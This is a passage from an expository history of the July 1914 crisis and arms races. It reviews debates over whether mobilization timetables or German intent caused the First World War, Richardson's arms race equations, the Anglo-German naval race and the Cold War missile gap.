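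News of Russia's partial mobilization led Bethmann to try to restrain Vienna, which the generals did not want. At three in the morning on 30 July, he sent a message urging Vienna to accept a negotiated solution and refusing to let Austria-Hungary drag Germany into a world war. The historian Marc Trachtenberg, in the forum by Jervis and colleagues, treats this as a serious change of course, because Bethmann had until then thought that Russia was bluffing. Van Evera argues instead that Germany had apparently decided to attack once it knew of the partial mobilization, in which case Russia's lack of a separate plan against Austria-Hungary mattered less than people suppose. But Bethmann's message is hard to reconcile with a settled decision for war. Later that day Moltke undercut it by urging Austria-Hungary to mobilize against Russia without delay, so Vienna received opposite advice from Germany's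 chancellor and its chief of the general staff.

Sazonov and the generals spent 30 July trying to persuade the Tsar to reinstate general mobilization. They feared that Germany was preparing in secret, and the army had discovered in 1912 that Austria-Hungary had mobilized in Galicia without Russian intelligence noticing. The Tsar said he did not want the moral responsibility for sending thousands of men to their deaths, but he gave way in the afternoon. Sazonov telephoned the chief of staff, Nikolai Yanushkevich, and told him he could now smash his telephone, so that nobody could reach him with another change of mind. The order went out at six in the evening.

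Sazonov seems to have believed that a general mobilization could stay secret for a while. The next morning the German ambassador brought one of the red posters calling up the reservists to his ministry, which amazed the officials there. Berlin had heard the first rumors late the previous night and received reliable confirmation at 11:45 a.m. on 31 July. Bethmann had promised Moltke and Falkenhayn a decision by noon. At one o'clock, 75 minutes after the confirmation and 19 hours after the Russian order, the German government proclaimed a state of imminent danger of war, the stage before mobilization.

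Germany's ambassador then delivered an ultimatum at midnight, giving Russia twelve hours to stop all its war measures. Germany gave France eighteen hours to say whether it would stay neutral. Austria-Hungary ordered general mobilization the same day. The Tsar telegraphed the Kaiser that his troops would make no provocative move while talks with Austria-Hungary continued. He probably meant it, and the Russian plan allowed him to keep such a promise. But the German generals were counting the days of Russian preparation, and a promise not to attack didn't slow that preparation.

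Neither ultimatum produced the answer Germany wanted. On the afternoon of 1 August, France and Germany ordered general mobilization within about an hour of each other. Germany declared war on Russia that evening.

### The Kaiser asks to turn the army east

Shortly after Kaiser Wilhelm II signed the mobilization order, a telegram arrived from his ambassador in London. The ambassador had misunderstood some vague remarks and believed that the British foreign secretary, Edward Grey, was offering to guarantee French neutrality if Germany did not attack France. Nobody in Berlin knew yet that he was mistaken.

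The Kaiser was delighted and called Moltke back to the palace. According to HistoryNet, he announced that Germany could now fight Russia alone and would march the whole army east. Moltke replied that this was impossible because "the deployment of millions cannot be improvised." An army sent east would arrive as a disorganized mob without supplies, he said, and the arrangements had taken a year to complete and could not be changed. "Your uncle would have given me a different answer," said the Kaiser, meaning the field marshal who had beaten France in 1870. The wording comes largely from Moltke's own recollections, so it may be more polished than what the two men said.

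The Kaiser and his advisers settled on a compromise in which the army would complete its deployment in the west and then, if France stayed neutral, send most of its forces east. He telegraphed King George V that for "technical reasons" he could not countermand the mobilization, but that he would use his troops elsewhere if Britain guaranteed French neutrality. Weapons and Warfare adds that Germany promised not to cross the French frontier before seven in the evening on 3 August, which required no change of plan because no crossing was due before then.

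The Kaiser also ordered a halt to the first scheduled move, the occupation of Luxembourg and its railways. A small detachment had already crossed the frontier, and Moltke was distraught. At about eleven that night, King George's reply made clear that there had been no such offer, and the Kaiser told Moltke he could do as he liked. The Kaiser had held up the start of the western campaign for several hours, but mobilization had continued.

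On the evening of 2 August, Germany gave Belgium twelve hours to agree to let German troops through, and Belgium refused. Germany declared war on France on 3 August, saying that it could not leave France to choose the moment for an attack. German troops entered Belgium the next morning. Britain demanded that they withdraw, and went to war when its ultimatum expired at eleven that night. Austria-Hungary, whose quarrel with Serbia had started the crisis, did not declare war on Russia until 6 August.

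### What was impossible, and why

Some limits in 1914 were physical. Nobody could move two million men to a frontier in a few days, and trains already on the line could not turn around without blocking those behind them. If Moltke meant that the whole army could not reverse direction overnight and arrive in good order, he was right.

But he did not have to do it overnight. The trains carrying the main German armies to the frontier would not start until the evening of 6 August, the fifth day of mobilization. Until then most of the traffic was men and horses going to depots, who had to go there whichever enemy the army was to fight. The railway staff would have had about five days to rewrite the later part of the timetable. That is very little time for a job that Moltke said would take a year, but they would have had less to do if they had kept an eastern timetable up to date.

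For years the German General Staff prepared a separate deployment against Russia, the *Großer Ostaufmarsch*, or Great Eastern Deployment. Moltke dropped it in April 1913, sixteen months before the Kaiser asked for it. From then on, as Stein points out, Germany could not in practice wage war on Russia without first waging war on France. HistoryNet's article describes a carefully prepared eastern plan as still available in August 1914. That can't be right if the staff had stopped preparing it, although an old version may have remained in the files.

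General Hermann von Staabs, a former head of the General Staff's railway department, took Moltke's answer as an insult to the railwaymen. In 1925 he published *Aufmarsch nach zwei Fronten* ("Deployment on Two Fronts"), in which he argued that the change had been feasible. According to HistoryNet, he claimed that four armies totaling a million men could have been moved east in ten days. HistoryNet also says that each year the railway staff practiced rerouting trains to deal with broken lines and changes in strategy.

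Staabs knew the system well, but he was defending his department's reputation and had years to work out a plan that would have been needed within days. By 1914 he commanded a division in East Prussia, and HistoryNet is wrong to say he was running the railways. He also proposed sending only four armies east and leaving the rest to guard the west, whereas the Kaiser had spoken of taking the whole army. Moltke may have been right about the Kaiser's version but wrong not to offer an alternative. Even a well-run move would have carried a military risk, since France had mobilized and might have attacked the weaker force left facing it.

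Russia's lack of a plan for mobilizing against Austria-Hungary alone is a similar case. Without one, the generals would have had to improvise, which really would have disrupted a later general mobilization. But Van Evera suspects that they never wrote the plan because they thought it dangerous and did not want civilians to use it. Direct evidence is scarce, so he infers this from their other opinions. They expected Germany to join any war between Russia and Austria-Hungary, so they saw little use in preparing for a war without Germany. He also cites suggestions that they exaggerated the difficulties when the question came up, and notes that historians have made the same complaint about the German generals.

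The need to seize Liège at once came entirely from earlier choices. A German plan from the elder Moltke's time had the army defend in the west and make a limited attack in the east. Under that plan, Germany could have mobilized and waited. Hamilton warns against imagining war plans as finished documents. The staffs revised them constantly, and France was on its seventeenth. A general could change almost nothing about the timetable in the week he needed it, but he could have asked for a different one the year before.

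Even the shortage of time was partly a matter of belief. Van Evera calculates that a government could gain at most two to four days by mobilizing first instead of second, based on when each side noticed the other's preparations. Russia's general mobilization stayed hidden for less than a day. A few days mattered a great deal to an army that had to defeat France in six weeks, but far less to one that planned to stay on the defensive.

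## Whether Europe's leaders had really lost control in 1914

Mobilization schedules explain why the generals wanted to move early, but they do not show whether the emperors and ministers who gave the orders still had a choice, or whether any of them wanted the war that followed. Some historians have described governments blundering into a war that none of them wanted, while others have argued that Germany wanted it.

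### The war as an accident

David Lloyd George, Britain's prime minister in the last two years of the war, later wrote that the nations had "slithered over the brink into the boiling cauldron of war", and that none had sought a war on such a scale. The historian A. J. P. Taylor's *War by Timetable* (1969) gave a name to the idea that mobilization timetables drove the countries into war. Barbara Tuchman wrote that heads of state had tried to back away at the end, but "the pull of military schedules dragged them forward."

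Some of the participants also described events as beyond their control. On 30 July Bethmann told the Prussian ministers that every government wanted peace, "but control had been lost, and the stone had started rolling." Three days earlier his confidant Kurt Riezler had written in his diary that the chancellor saw a fate stronger than human power hanging over Europe. In the forum by Jervis and colleagues, the historian Stephen Schuker discounts the speech because he thinks Bethmann meant it to reach the Social Democrats, whose support he needed. That objection doesn't apply to Riezler's private diary, but Bethmann may have talked about fate to avoid talking about his own decisions.

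Schuker thinks the idea that the war was an accident appealed to American strategists because they feared that the Cold War might turn into a real war by mistake. Their worry about miscalculation helped lead to the hotline between Moscow and Washington in 1963. The US government also subsidized a simulation in which volunteers played the leaders of 1914, and the researchers concluded that, on a rational basis, the war should not have happened.

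The claim that soldiers forced politicians into war fits the evidence badly. Britain's cabinet kept the final say. In 1912 the French leader Raymond Poincaré refused to let General Joffre plan an advance into Belgium, because it would alienate Britain. When the Tsar's chief of staff told him that mobilization could not be stopped, the Tsar answered, "stop it all the same." German generals had more influence than generals in the other countries and had been pressing for war since 1912, but Schuker argues that civilians still made the decision. Copeland and Trachtenberg, who disagree about most of the crisis, also reject the idea that mobilization schedules forced political leaders into war.

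### The war Germany wanted

In two books published in 1961 and 1969, the historian Fritz Fischer used newly opened archives to argue that Germany bore the main responsibility for the war. He claimed that its leaders decided in early July 1914 to use the archduke's murder to start a war against France and Russia. He traced the decision back to a meeting on 8 December 1912, at which Moltke told the Kaiser that war was unavoidable and that the sooner it came, the better. The navy wanted another eighteen months to widen the Kiel Canal for its newest battleships. Fischer took this to mean that the leaders had chosen war but postponed it. Nearly all historians have since abandoned the claim that Germany chose war in 1912, and in 1988 Fischer denied ever having made it.

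Trachtenberg checked some of Fischer's other evidence against the original documents. On 30 July, Bethmann had summarized Sazonov's statements that Russia did not want war and that its mobilization was less serious than a western one. Fischer quoted this as Bethmann's own admission, which seemed to show that Germany was using Russia's general mobilization as a pretext. But Sazonov had been talking about the partial mobilization against Austria-Hungary, and Berlin didn't learn of the general one until the next day.

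Jagow's letter of 18 July to the ambassador in London is harder to interpret. According to Fischer, Jagow argued that a struggle between Teuton and Slav was bound to come and that this was the best moment for it. Trachtenberg points out that the letter contains no such phrase. Jagow argued that Russia was not ready to fight and would probably stay out, so the war with Serbia could remain local. Schuker replies by quoting the end of the letter, where Jagow says he does not want a preventive war, "but if the opportunity offers itself, we must not recoil." Trachtenberg's and Schuker's readings are compatible. Jagow seems to have hoped for a small war and been prepared to accept a large one, which is less than Fischer claimed.

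Fischer also thought Germany's rulers wanted a war to protect their position at home, but few historians still believe this. Bethmann said in June 1914 that a world war would greatly strengthen the Social Democrats and might bring down some thrones.

Like Fischer, Lieber (2007) argued in *The New History of World War I* that the war was deliberate. He held that German leaders went to war "with eyes wide open" to dominate the continent, knowing that the fighting would almost certainly be long and bloody. In his view, they neither lost control of events nor attacked out of fear that their enemies would move first. There is good evidence that Moltke, at least, had few illusions. In 1905 he predicted that a war against France alone would be a "long and tedious struggle". On the night of 30 July 1914 he broke down in tears after telling his adjutant that Britain would join in and that nobody knew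 how the war would end. But foreseeing a catastrophe does not prove a wish for conquest, since a leader may accept a catastrophe because he thinks the alternative is worse.

In the forum by Jervis and colleagues, Copeland argues that Germany's leaders preferred a general war to peace because they feared Russia's rise. He says that any other account has to explain two puzzling decisions.

Germany restrained Austria-Hungary in the winter of 1912–13, when Austria-Hungary and Russia both had troops mobilized along their common border, but urged it on in July 1914. Copeland argues that Germany changed its policy because it had finished its military preparations by 1914, which it had not done in 1912. Another possible explanation is that the archduke's murder gave Austria-Hungary a much stronger grievance.

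The other is Germany's declaration of war on Russia on 1 August, weeks before it expected to fight there. Germany delayed declaring war on France, which it was about to attack. Bethmann told his angry generals that international law required a declaration, although Germany was about to break international law by invading Belgium. Copeland concludes that Bethmann wanted to prevent a last-minute settlement between Russia and Austria-Hungary. He also cites Moltke's remark when the Kaiser wanted to halt the advance in the west: "All we need now is for Russia to back off as well."

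The declaration of war is difficult to explain if Germany was trying to keep the peace. Moltke's remark is good evidence that he wanted to go ahead, though he may have been speaking in exasperation, and it is weaker evidence about Bethmann. Copeland's best evidence on Bethmann is a conversation that Riezler recorded on 8 July. Bethmann said that if war did not come, Germany would still have the prospect of splitting the Entente, the alignment of France, Russia and Britain. Copeland reads "still" as proof that the diplomatic victory was only Bethmann's second choice, which is a lot to infer from one word. Bethmann's appeal to Vienna early on 30 July also counts against that reading.

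### Why Russia did not wait

Almost everyone in this dispute accepts that some German leaders were thinking about preventive war. Bethmann said in 1918 that the war had been preventive "in a certain sense", and that the generals had told him Germany could still fight in 1914 without being defeated, but not two years later. Russia was due to complete its military program and its railways to the west in about 1917.

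Germany could have tried to keep up. The historian Niall Ferguson, whom Trachtenberg cites, calculated that it spent only 3.5 percent of its national income on its armed forces just before the war, and argued that it could have afforded more if its political system had been able to raise the money. Schuker thinks the fear was a fantasy. German leaders had no intelligence that a stronger Russia would attack them, and their ambassador in London reminded Jagow that people had been predicting such an attack since Bismarck's time. Jervis finds the fear more reasonable. But even if Schuker is right and German leaders went to war because of a bad forecast, they still chose to do so.

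The same shift in power gave Russia a strong reason to back down in 1914 and wait, since it was likely to be much stronger by 1917. Jack Levy and the historian William Mulligan have examined why it didn't. Russia's war and navy ministers expected their forces to be inferior until 1917 or 1918. The war minister, Vladimir Sukhomlinov, took a hard line in official meetings but made sure through private channels that Sazonov knew how weak the army was.

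In Schuker's account of the ministers' meeting on 24 July, Sazonov argued that Russia had already backed down twice in five years, and that a third surrender would destroy its prestige in the Balkans, invite further challenges and might cause unrest at home. The agriculture minister, Alexander Krivoshein, said that nobody in Russia wanted war, but concessions might not prevent one. Sazonov told the Tsar that Germany and Austria-Hungary would not have written such an ultimatum unless they wanted a general war.

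Waiting is a good strategy for a rising state only if concessions delay an attack. Fearon's model includes cases where the declining state attacks no matter what its rival concedes. Russia could not tell whether it was in such a case, and it never tested this by making a large concession.

### Shared responsibility

Long before Fischer, the Italian historian Luigi Albertini had written three volumes blaming several governments for the war, and The Common Reader's *Causes At War* describes his case as excellent. Christopher Clark revived that view in *The Sleepwalkers* (2012), which describes governments reacting quickly to one another with poor understanding and little trust. Clark gives more weight than Fischer did to Serbian nationalism, Russia's support for it, and France's support for Russia.

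Trachtenberg accepts much of this and finds French parallels for some of the most damaging German evidence. On 31 July a Bavarian officer saw "beaming faces everywhere" in the war ministry in Berlin. The day before, the Russian military attaché in Paris had noticed "unconcealed joy" among the French general staff. General Édouard de Castelnau, one of France's most senior officers, wrote that there would never be a better strategic occasion. On 6 August Poincaré, by then president, noted that the worst possible outcome would be for Germany to accept American mediation.

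Copeland replies that these Frenchmen, unlike the Germans, were not choosing between war and peace. By the end of July, French leaders thought Germany had already ruled out peace, and they were relieved that they would at least be fighting alongside Russia. France even pulled its troops back ten kilometers from the frontier. Schuker adds that French generals had little political influence, and that France, with 41 million people, was unlikely to choose a war against Germany, with 68 million.

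Copeland's distinction weakens the parallel, especially since Poincaré wrote his note after the war had begun, but it doesn't cover the evidence from 1912. In October of that year Poincaré told the Russian ambassador that he was not afraid of having to start a war under certain circumstances, and French leaders were sometimes annoyed during the year that Russia was not firmer over Serbia. This was well before anyone thought Germany had made war certain. This evidence shows that France was willing to run risks, though not that it would have chosen war over peace.

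### The risk of war as a means of bargaining

Trachtenberg's own explanation, in the forum by Jervis and colleagues, begins with the point that Russian, French and German leaders all knew roughly what would follow from a general mobilization in Russia. The Russians hid their early preparations, which they would not have needed to do if they had thought them harmless. A Russian document of 1912 had recommended "clever diplomatic negotiations" to calm the enemy while the army got ready. On 30 July 1914 France advised Russia to announce that it was slowing its preparations while continuing them. About a week earlier, Bethmann had said that if Russia mobilized, Germany would have to strike at once.

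They went ahead partly because the danger was useful. A government that wants its rival to compromise has to convince it that the alternative is war, and it can't do that without making war more likely. Thomas Schelling called this a competition in risk taking. Suppose that a government values a rival's retreat at 10, its own retreat at 4 and a war at −20. If it stands firm and the chance of war is *p*, it can expect

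10(1 − *p*) − 20*p*,

which is at least 4 as long as *p* is no higher than 20 percent. A government that thinks retreat would be ruinous, and values it at −5, will accept a risk of up to 50 percent. Neither government wants war, and neither has lost control of itself, but if enough of them take such risks, some of the crises will end in war.

This is why Trachtenberg rejects the picture of diplomats approaching a settlement until the soldiers interrupted them. Negotiations became serious only because military preparations had frightened people. Bethmann's appeal to Vienna, for instance, came only after Russia's partial mobilization. On 29 July Grey offered to obtain "every possible satisfaction" for Austria-Hungary if it accepted mediation. Two days later he was ready to promise that if Germany made a reasonable proposal and France and Russia rejected it, Britain would have nothing more to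 do with the consequences. Albertini thought Grey should have acted six or seven days earlier, but the other governments would have had less reason to listen then.

The same preparations could have the opposite effect. German leaders could conclude that if Russia was willing to risk war over Serbia while still weak, it would be impossible to live with once it was strong, and that they had better fight now. Trachtenberg thinks Bethmann felt both pressures during the night of 29 July, and that the crisis could easily have ended differently.

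Schuker objects that Trachtenberg brings back railway timetables as a cause of the war when he argues that Russia's general mobilization cut short a process that would normally have led to agreement. Schuker thinks there was little to cut short, because Germany had no intention of making Austria-Hungary accept mediation. He adds that the Russian army could have mobilized and waited. This is true but does little to support his objection, since the Russians knew that the German army could not do the same.

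Trachtenberg's account resembles the game of chicken, in which two drivers race towards each other and each hopes the other will swerve, but both would rather swerve than crash. Copeland makes the more basic objection that Germany wanted war. If war is worth 6 to a government instead of −20, standing firm is better than retreating whatever the value of *p*, and no warning of war will make that government back down.

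### What each government wanted most

Copeland sets out these disagreements as rankings of the possible outcomes. The table adapts those rankings, listing outcomes from most to least preferred. In the table, a "local war" is between Austria-Hungary and Serbia, a "continental war" is among the great powers without Britain, and a "world war" is one that Britain joins.

| | If the governments gambled and lost | If Germany wanted war |
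|---|---|---|
| **Germany** | Local war, settlement, status quo, continental war, world war | Continental war, local war, settlement, status quo; position of world war uncertain |
| **Austria-Hungary** | Local war first, the two larger wars last | The same |
| **Russia** | Settlement, status quo, local war, world war, continental war | Status quo or settlement, then world war, continental war |
| **France** | Settlement, status quo, local war, world war, continental war | Status quo, settlement, world war, continental war |
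| **Britain** | Peace first, but world war above a German conquest of France | The same |

Copeland left British intervention out of his rankings, so the positions of world war, and all of Britain's row, are inferred from how the governments behaved. Germany tried to keep Britain neutral, while France and Russia wanted British help. Russia may also have ranked a continental war above a local one, if it preferred fighting to letting Austria-Hungary crush Serbia.

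The middle column fits Trachtenberg's account, as well as those of Lloyd George and Clark, who differ from him mainly over how clearly the leaders saw the danger. On these rankings, the war was unwanted, but any one of several governments could have stopped it. Austria-Hungary could have halted its attack, Russia could have put off general mobilization, and Germany could have put off its ultimatum. Each thought that holding back would do it too much harm, so the claim that the alternatives were unacceptable has more support here than the claim that nobody had the power to act.

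In the right-hand column, which fits Copeland and Lieber, Germany could have ended the crisis by changing its own policy but chose not to, so the war was not a runaway process. To Russia and France it would still have seemed unstoppable, because nothing they were prepared to offer would have satisfied Germany. Even so, Germany may not have wanted a world war. Bethmann may have preferred a continental war to peace, but peace to a world war. That would help explain his message to Vienna, which he sent a few hours after Grey had warned that Britain would probably intervene.

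The rankings also treat each government as one person, which is misleading for Germany. Moltke's conduct fits the right-hand column. The Kaiser's request on 1 August to turn the army east suggests he would have preferred a smaller war than his generals had planned. Bethmann is the hardest to place, and much of the disagreement over whether Germany lost control is about him.

### What is left of the timetables

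According to Cambridge University Press, nearly every scholar with a theory of international conflict is drawn to the First World War, and several of their theories concern rigid military routines and misperception. Francis Gavin has warned that strategists still rely on a version of 1914 that historians have since revised. The Foreign Policy Research Institute's *Rethinking the “Lessons” of the First World War* (2018) also criticizes people who search the past to support what they already believe, as well as the popular image of the leaders of 1914 as unusually incompetent sleepwalkers.

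Historians have not agreed on a single account to replace the old one. Lieber argues that Germany set out to dominate Europe, Copeland that it feared decline, and Trachtenberg that it was gambling. All three accounts are incompatible with the idea that railway schedules started the war by themselves. The historian Thomas Otte, whose study of the crisis is the subject of *Book of the Month July Crisis*, also argues that the war was not inevitable and that different outcomes were possible at different stages.

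The timetables did make restraint harder, above all for Germany, and by 31 July Bethmann had only hours to decide. But Lebow (2014), in *What can international relations theory learn*, concludes from recent historical work that leaders tended to exaggerate both the constraints on themselves and the freedom of everyone else. If each government believed that only its rivals were free to stop, each had a reason to wait for a rival to do so.

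Still, both the Tsar and the Kaiser held their generals back for a few hours. Britain's prime minister told the Germans at the last minute that Britain would stay out if they fought only in the east and remained on the defensive in the west. Leaders could delay a little, at some military disadvantage, but they had made almost no plans for using the time. Trachtenberg is astonished at how little thought any government had given to the terms of a settlement that would satisfy Austria-Hungary and leave Serbia independent.

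## Arms races: action, reaction and how they end

The leaders of July 1914 had days to decide, and near the end only hours, but they had spent years building their armies and fleets. Arms races move slowly enough for ministers to argue over each ship or missile and for parliaments to vote on the money, so if one gets out of control, lack of time is not the reason.

### Richardson's equations

The English physicist Lewis Fry Richardson, a pioneer of mathematical weather forecasting, tried to describe arms races in the same way as he had described the atmosphere. In *Arms and Insecurity* (1949) he wrote *x* for one country's level of arms, *y* for its rival's, and two equations for how fast each level changes:

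dx/dt = ky − ax + g

dy/dt = lx − by + h

The term *ky* is the first country's reaction to its rival's arms. The more arms the rival has, the faster the country arms, and *k* measures how strongly it reacts. The term −*ax* represents cost, because a country with many weapons finds it harder to pay for more. Richardson called *a* the fatigue coefficient. The constant *g* represents grievance, an ambition or resentment that would make the country arm even if its rival had no weapons. It can be negative if the two countries are on good terms. In the second equation, *l*, *b* and *h* are the rival's equivalents of *k*, *a* and *g*.

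Suppose *a*, *b*, *g* and *h* are all 1, and each side reacts at half strength, with *k* and *l* at 0.5. When both countries have 1 unit of arms, each country's arms grow at a rate of 0.5 − 1 + 1, or 0.5. When both have 2, the rate is 1 − 2 + 1, or zero, and the race stops. If something pushed both up to 3, they would fall back to 2.

If *k* and *l* are instead 1.2, each side grows at 2.4 − 2 + 1, or 1.4, when both have 2 units, and at 3 when both have 10. Starting from nothing, each has about 32 units after ten periods and about 268 after twenty. In general, the race settles if *ab* is larger than *kl*, and grows without limit if *kl* is larger than *ab*. Schelling's nervous householder and burglar had the same kind of condition. A race that will eventually settle can still go a long way first. With *k* and *l* at 0.9 it stops at 10 units each, and at 0.99 it stops at 100. People living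 through such a race might not be able to tell whether it would settle.

Goodwill can turn the unstable case into one with a tipping point. If *k* and *l* are 1.2 and *g* and *h* are −1, two countries that start with 6 units each will race upward, but if they start with 4 units each, they will disarm completely.

One country acting alone can stop even the unstable race, so it is not a runaway process in the strict sense. Suppose the first country lowers its *k* from 1.2 to 0.5 while its rival goes on reacting at 1.2. Then *kl* is 0.6, and the race settles with the first country at 3.75 and the rival at 5.5. To stop the race this way, the first country has to accept having about two-thirds of its rival's strength for good. Some governments would tolerate that and others would not, so the outcome again depends on which alternatives people are willing to accept.

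Richardson tested the idea on the combined defense budgets of France, Russia, Germany and Austria-Hungary, which rose from £199 million in 1909 to £289 million in 1913. The yearly increases were 5.6, 10.1, 23.8 and 50.3 million, and when he plotted them against the totals they fell almost on a straight line, as the equations predict, though there were only four points. The historian Eric Dorn Brose's figures for the same countries' army spending, in an article for 1914-1918-online, add up to about £168 million in both 1909 and 1911, then rise 39 percent by 1913. A crisis over Morocco in 1911 and war in the Balkans in 1912 came just before or during that rise. The equations can represent such crises only if the grievances are allowed to change whenever that improves the fit.

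The model's main weakness is that each country reacts to what its rival has today and does not look ahead. A government that expected its rival to match every new ship might decide that another ship was not worth building, or might build ten at once in the hope that the rival would give up. Richardson acknowledged this, saying that his equations described "what people would do if they did not stop to think." They are most useful as a baseline for judging whether governments in a real race did any better.

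### Battleships

Admiral Alfred von Tirpitz, who ran Germany's naval office from 1897, wanted a fleet about two-thirds the size of Britain's. He did not expect it to defeat the Royal Navy, but he thought it could do enough damage to leave Britain exposed to France and Russia, so the British would prefer to make concessions. The plan depended on Britain not reacting.

In 1904 Britain had 39 battleships built or under construction and Germany had 24. In February 1906 Britain launched HMS *Dreadnought*, which had ten 12-inch guns instead of the usual four and steamed at 21 knots instead of 18. It made every older battleship look obsolete, including Britain's own, so Germany could hope to compete from a more equal start. Tirpitz decided to match it without consulting the chancellor, the treasury or the foreign ministry.

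In 1908 a new German law raised the building rate from three large ships a year to four, though Britain had not been speeding up its own building. The previous December, the Admiralty had proposed to lay down only one dreadnought and one armored cruiser in the coming year, and the Liberal government wanted the money for social programs. The German law ended that plan. In the autumn the British naval attaché in Berlin reported that Germany was secretly starting another battleship early. In fact, the Schichau shipyard had asked for an advance contract to avoid laying off workers in Danzig.

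The result was the naval panic of 1909. Reginald McKenna, the minister for the navy, warned Parliament that Germany might have 17 dreadnoughts and battle cruisers by the spring of 1912, though it turned out to have nine. The Conservatives campaigned on the slogan "We want eight and we won't wait". Winston Churchill, then one of the ministers opposed to the expense, later recalled that the Admiralty had asked for six ships, the economizers had offered four, and the two sides had settled on eight.

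The two governments also tried to negotiate. In 1909 Germany offered to build more slowly if Britain first promised to stay neutral in a continental war. Britain wanted the slowdown first, and would not promise a neutrality that might let Germany defeat France and Russia. Britain's war minister, Richard Haldane, went to Berlin in February 1912 and came back without an agreement. Both sides could have accepted fewer ships, but the talks failed because Germany wanted British neutrality in return, a much bigger commitment than a naval treaty.

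Germany then slowed down anyway. As 1914-1918-online records, its shipbuilding budget fell by 15 percent after 1911 because the army needed the money.

| | Britain | Germany |
|---|---|---|
| Battleships built or under construction, 1904 | 39 | 24 |
| Dreadnoughts and battle cruisers, 1914–15 | 34 | 22 |
| Rise in shipbuilding budget, 1902–04 to 1911–13 | 38% | 131% |
| Navy spending, 1913 | £48.8 million | £23.8 million |
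| Army spending, 1913 | £28.3 million | £78.3 million |

Germany had more than doubled its shipbuilding budget, and its fleet had gone from 62 to 65 percent of Britain's. Early in 1913 Tirpitz told the German parliament that he could accept a ratio of 16 British ships to 10 German ones, which was close to the existing ratio.

This is better described as a race that Britain won than as a runaway process. Germany could stop by changing its own policy, and it did. In Richardson's terms, Germany's fatigue coefficient was higher. The British government could tax incomes, while Germany's central government relied on consumption taxes until 1913 and borrowed to pay for half of its dreadnoughts. Germany also had two land frontiers to defend. Lloyd George had told the German ambassador in 1908 that every Englishman would spend his last penny to keep the lead at sea, and Germany could eventually see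 that he meant it.

But the victory did not make Europe safer. Britain had moved its newest battleships home from the Mediterranean and left that sea largely to France, which tied the two countries more closely. Germany spent the money it saved on ships on a land arms race, in which France lengthened military service from two years to three and Russia planned to enlarge its peacetime army by 45 percent by 1917. That race was still speeding up in July 1914, and it made German generals more eager to fight soon.

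Brose goes further and argues that the naval race turned a European war into a world war by drawing in Britain and then Turkey. He has a good case on Turkey. Britain seized two dreadnoughts that its shipyards had just finished for the Turkish navy, the Turks were furious, and Germany gave them two warships of its own. The naval race's role in Britain's entry is less clear, since Britain would have had reason to fear a German conquest of France even if Tirpitz had never built a battleship.

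### The missile gap

Half a century after the panic of 1909, the United States went through something similar. When the Soviet Union launched the first satellite in October 1957, Americans worried that it would soon have far more intercontinental ballistic missiles (ICBMs) than they did. These missiles could reach the United States in about half an hour. In August 1958, intelligence analysts estimated that the Soviet Union could have 100 ICBMs in 1960 and perhaps 500 a year or two later. John F. Kennedy made the "missile gap" a theme of his presidential campaign.

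The agencies disagreed about how large the Soviet force would be. *Briefing Notes re Soviet Capabilities for Long Range Attack* (1961), a memorandum prepared for a senior CIA official, lists what each agency predicted in 1960.

| Prediction made in 1960 | Soviet ICBMs on launchers, mid-1961 | Mid-1963 |
|---|---|---|
| Army and Navy | 50 | 200 |
| CIA | 150 | 400 |
| Air Force | 200 | 700 |

The Air Force, which would operate most of the American missiles built in reply, had the highest figures. The Army and Navy, which competed with it for money, had the lowest. With so little evidence, analysts had to rely on assumptions, and each service had reasons to find some assumptions more natural than others, so the difference doesn't prove that anyone was dishonest.

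Satellite photographs settled the matter in 1961. In September a new national intelligence estimate, *Strength and Deployment of Soviet Long Range Ballistic Missile Forces*, cut the Soviet total to between 10 and 25 launchers. The Air Force's intelligence chief dissented and put the total at about 50. The Soviets apparently had four, while the United States already had several dozen.

The earlier estimates had mostly measured what Soviet factories could build. According to the September estimate, Soviet leaders had probably decided in about 1958 to deploy only a few of their clumsy first ICBMs and wait for a better design. They had meanwhile built 250 to 300 launchers for shorter-range missiles, most of them aimed at Europe. The Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, had also encouraged the mistake by boasting that his factories turned out missiles like sausages. The boast helped bring about an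 American buildup that left the Soviet Union much further behind.

Robert McNamara, Kennedy's defense secretary, gave his own account of the arms race in a speech in San Francisco in September 1967. In 1961, he said, the United States had no proof that the Soviet Union was planning a large missile force but could not rule it out, so it built enough missiles to be safe in the worst case. The Soviet force did not grow as feared, which left the United States with a bigger lead than it had planned or needed, and the Soviet Union then reacted to that lead. "It is precisely this action-reaction phenomenon that fuels an arms race," McNamara said. In the same speech he announced a small missile defense system but warned against a large one, which he expected the Soviet Union to answer with more missiles.

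The strategist Albert Wohlstetter attacked this account in *Is There a Strategic Arms Race?* (1974). He examined the forecasts that defense secretaries gave Congress in the 1960s and found that, after the overestimates of the missile gap, they had been too low. In most cases the Soviet Union later had more missiles than the top of the forecast range. Meanwhile, American spending on strategic weapons, adjusted for inflation, had fallen by more than half from its peak around 1960. Wohlstetter argued that this record did not fit the claim that the United States was overreacting to exaggerated fears.

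He was right about the forecasts. The estimates of the 1960s missed how much Soviet leaders would sacrifice to match or exceed American missile forces, according to *Soviet Strategic Force Development*, a retrospective CIA history. The United States stopped at 1,054 ICBMs in 1967, but by October 1972 the Soviet Union had an estimated 1,527 ICBM launchers. Harold Brown, defense secretary in the late 1970s, complained that "when we build they build; when we cut they build."

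Still, the evidence partly supports McNamara's account. The Soviet buildup began after the American one, and a country that is catching up may keep building for years after its rival has stopped. The United States also kept competing after 1967 by putting several warheads on each missile, which a count of missiles does not show. But the evidence rules out a steady exchange in which each side set its budget in response to the other's. The reactions came late, often involved a different kind of weapon, and were sometimes aimed at forces that did not exist.

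### Budgets, services and suppliers

In 1961 the estimate of the Soviet force fell by more than four-fifths, but the American buildup went ahead, which suggests that Soviet weapons were not the only thing driving it. Some White House advisers thought a few hundred of the new Minuteman missiles would be enough, while the Air Force wanted two or three thousand. McNamara eventually settled on a thousand, which he reportedly said was the smallest number he could take to Congress.

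The bomber gap of the mid-1950s had followed the same course. American analysts counted the Soviet bombers at one airfield, which held the whole fleet, and assumed that other airfields held similar numbers. The US Air Force expanded its fleet to more than 2,500 bombers in response, and kept most of them after the error became known.

Germany's navy also had supporters, including a Navy League that campaigned for more ships. In 1908, the year before he resigned, Chancellor Bernhard von Bülow began to doubt the program because it was ruining the budget and uniting Germany's rivals. Tirpitz replied that the country had already invested too much to stop, and that the coalition of parties behind the program might react unpredictably if the government abandoned it.

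These pressures make a race harder to end because a shipyard or an air force will want its contracts whatever the enemy does, so reassurance from abroad may change little. But they also make it easier to end, because a government has far more power over its own admirals and suppliers than over a foreign state. Germany, for example, moved money from its navy to its army without needing Britain's agreement.

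### Do arms races lead to war?

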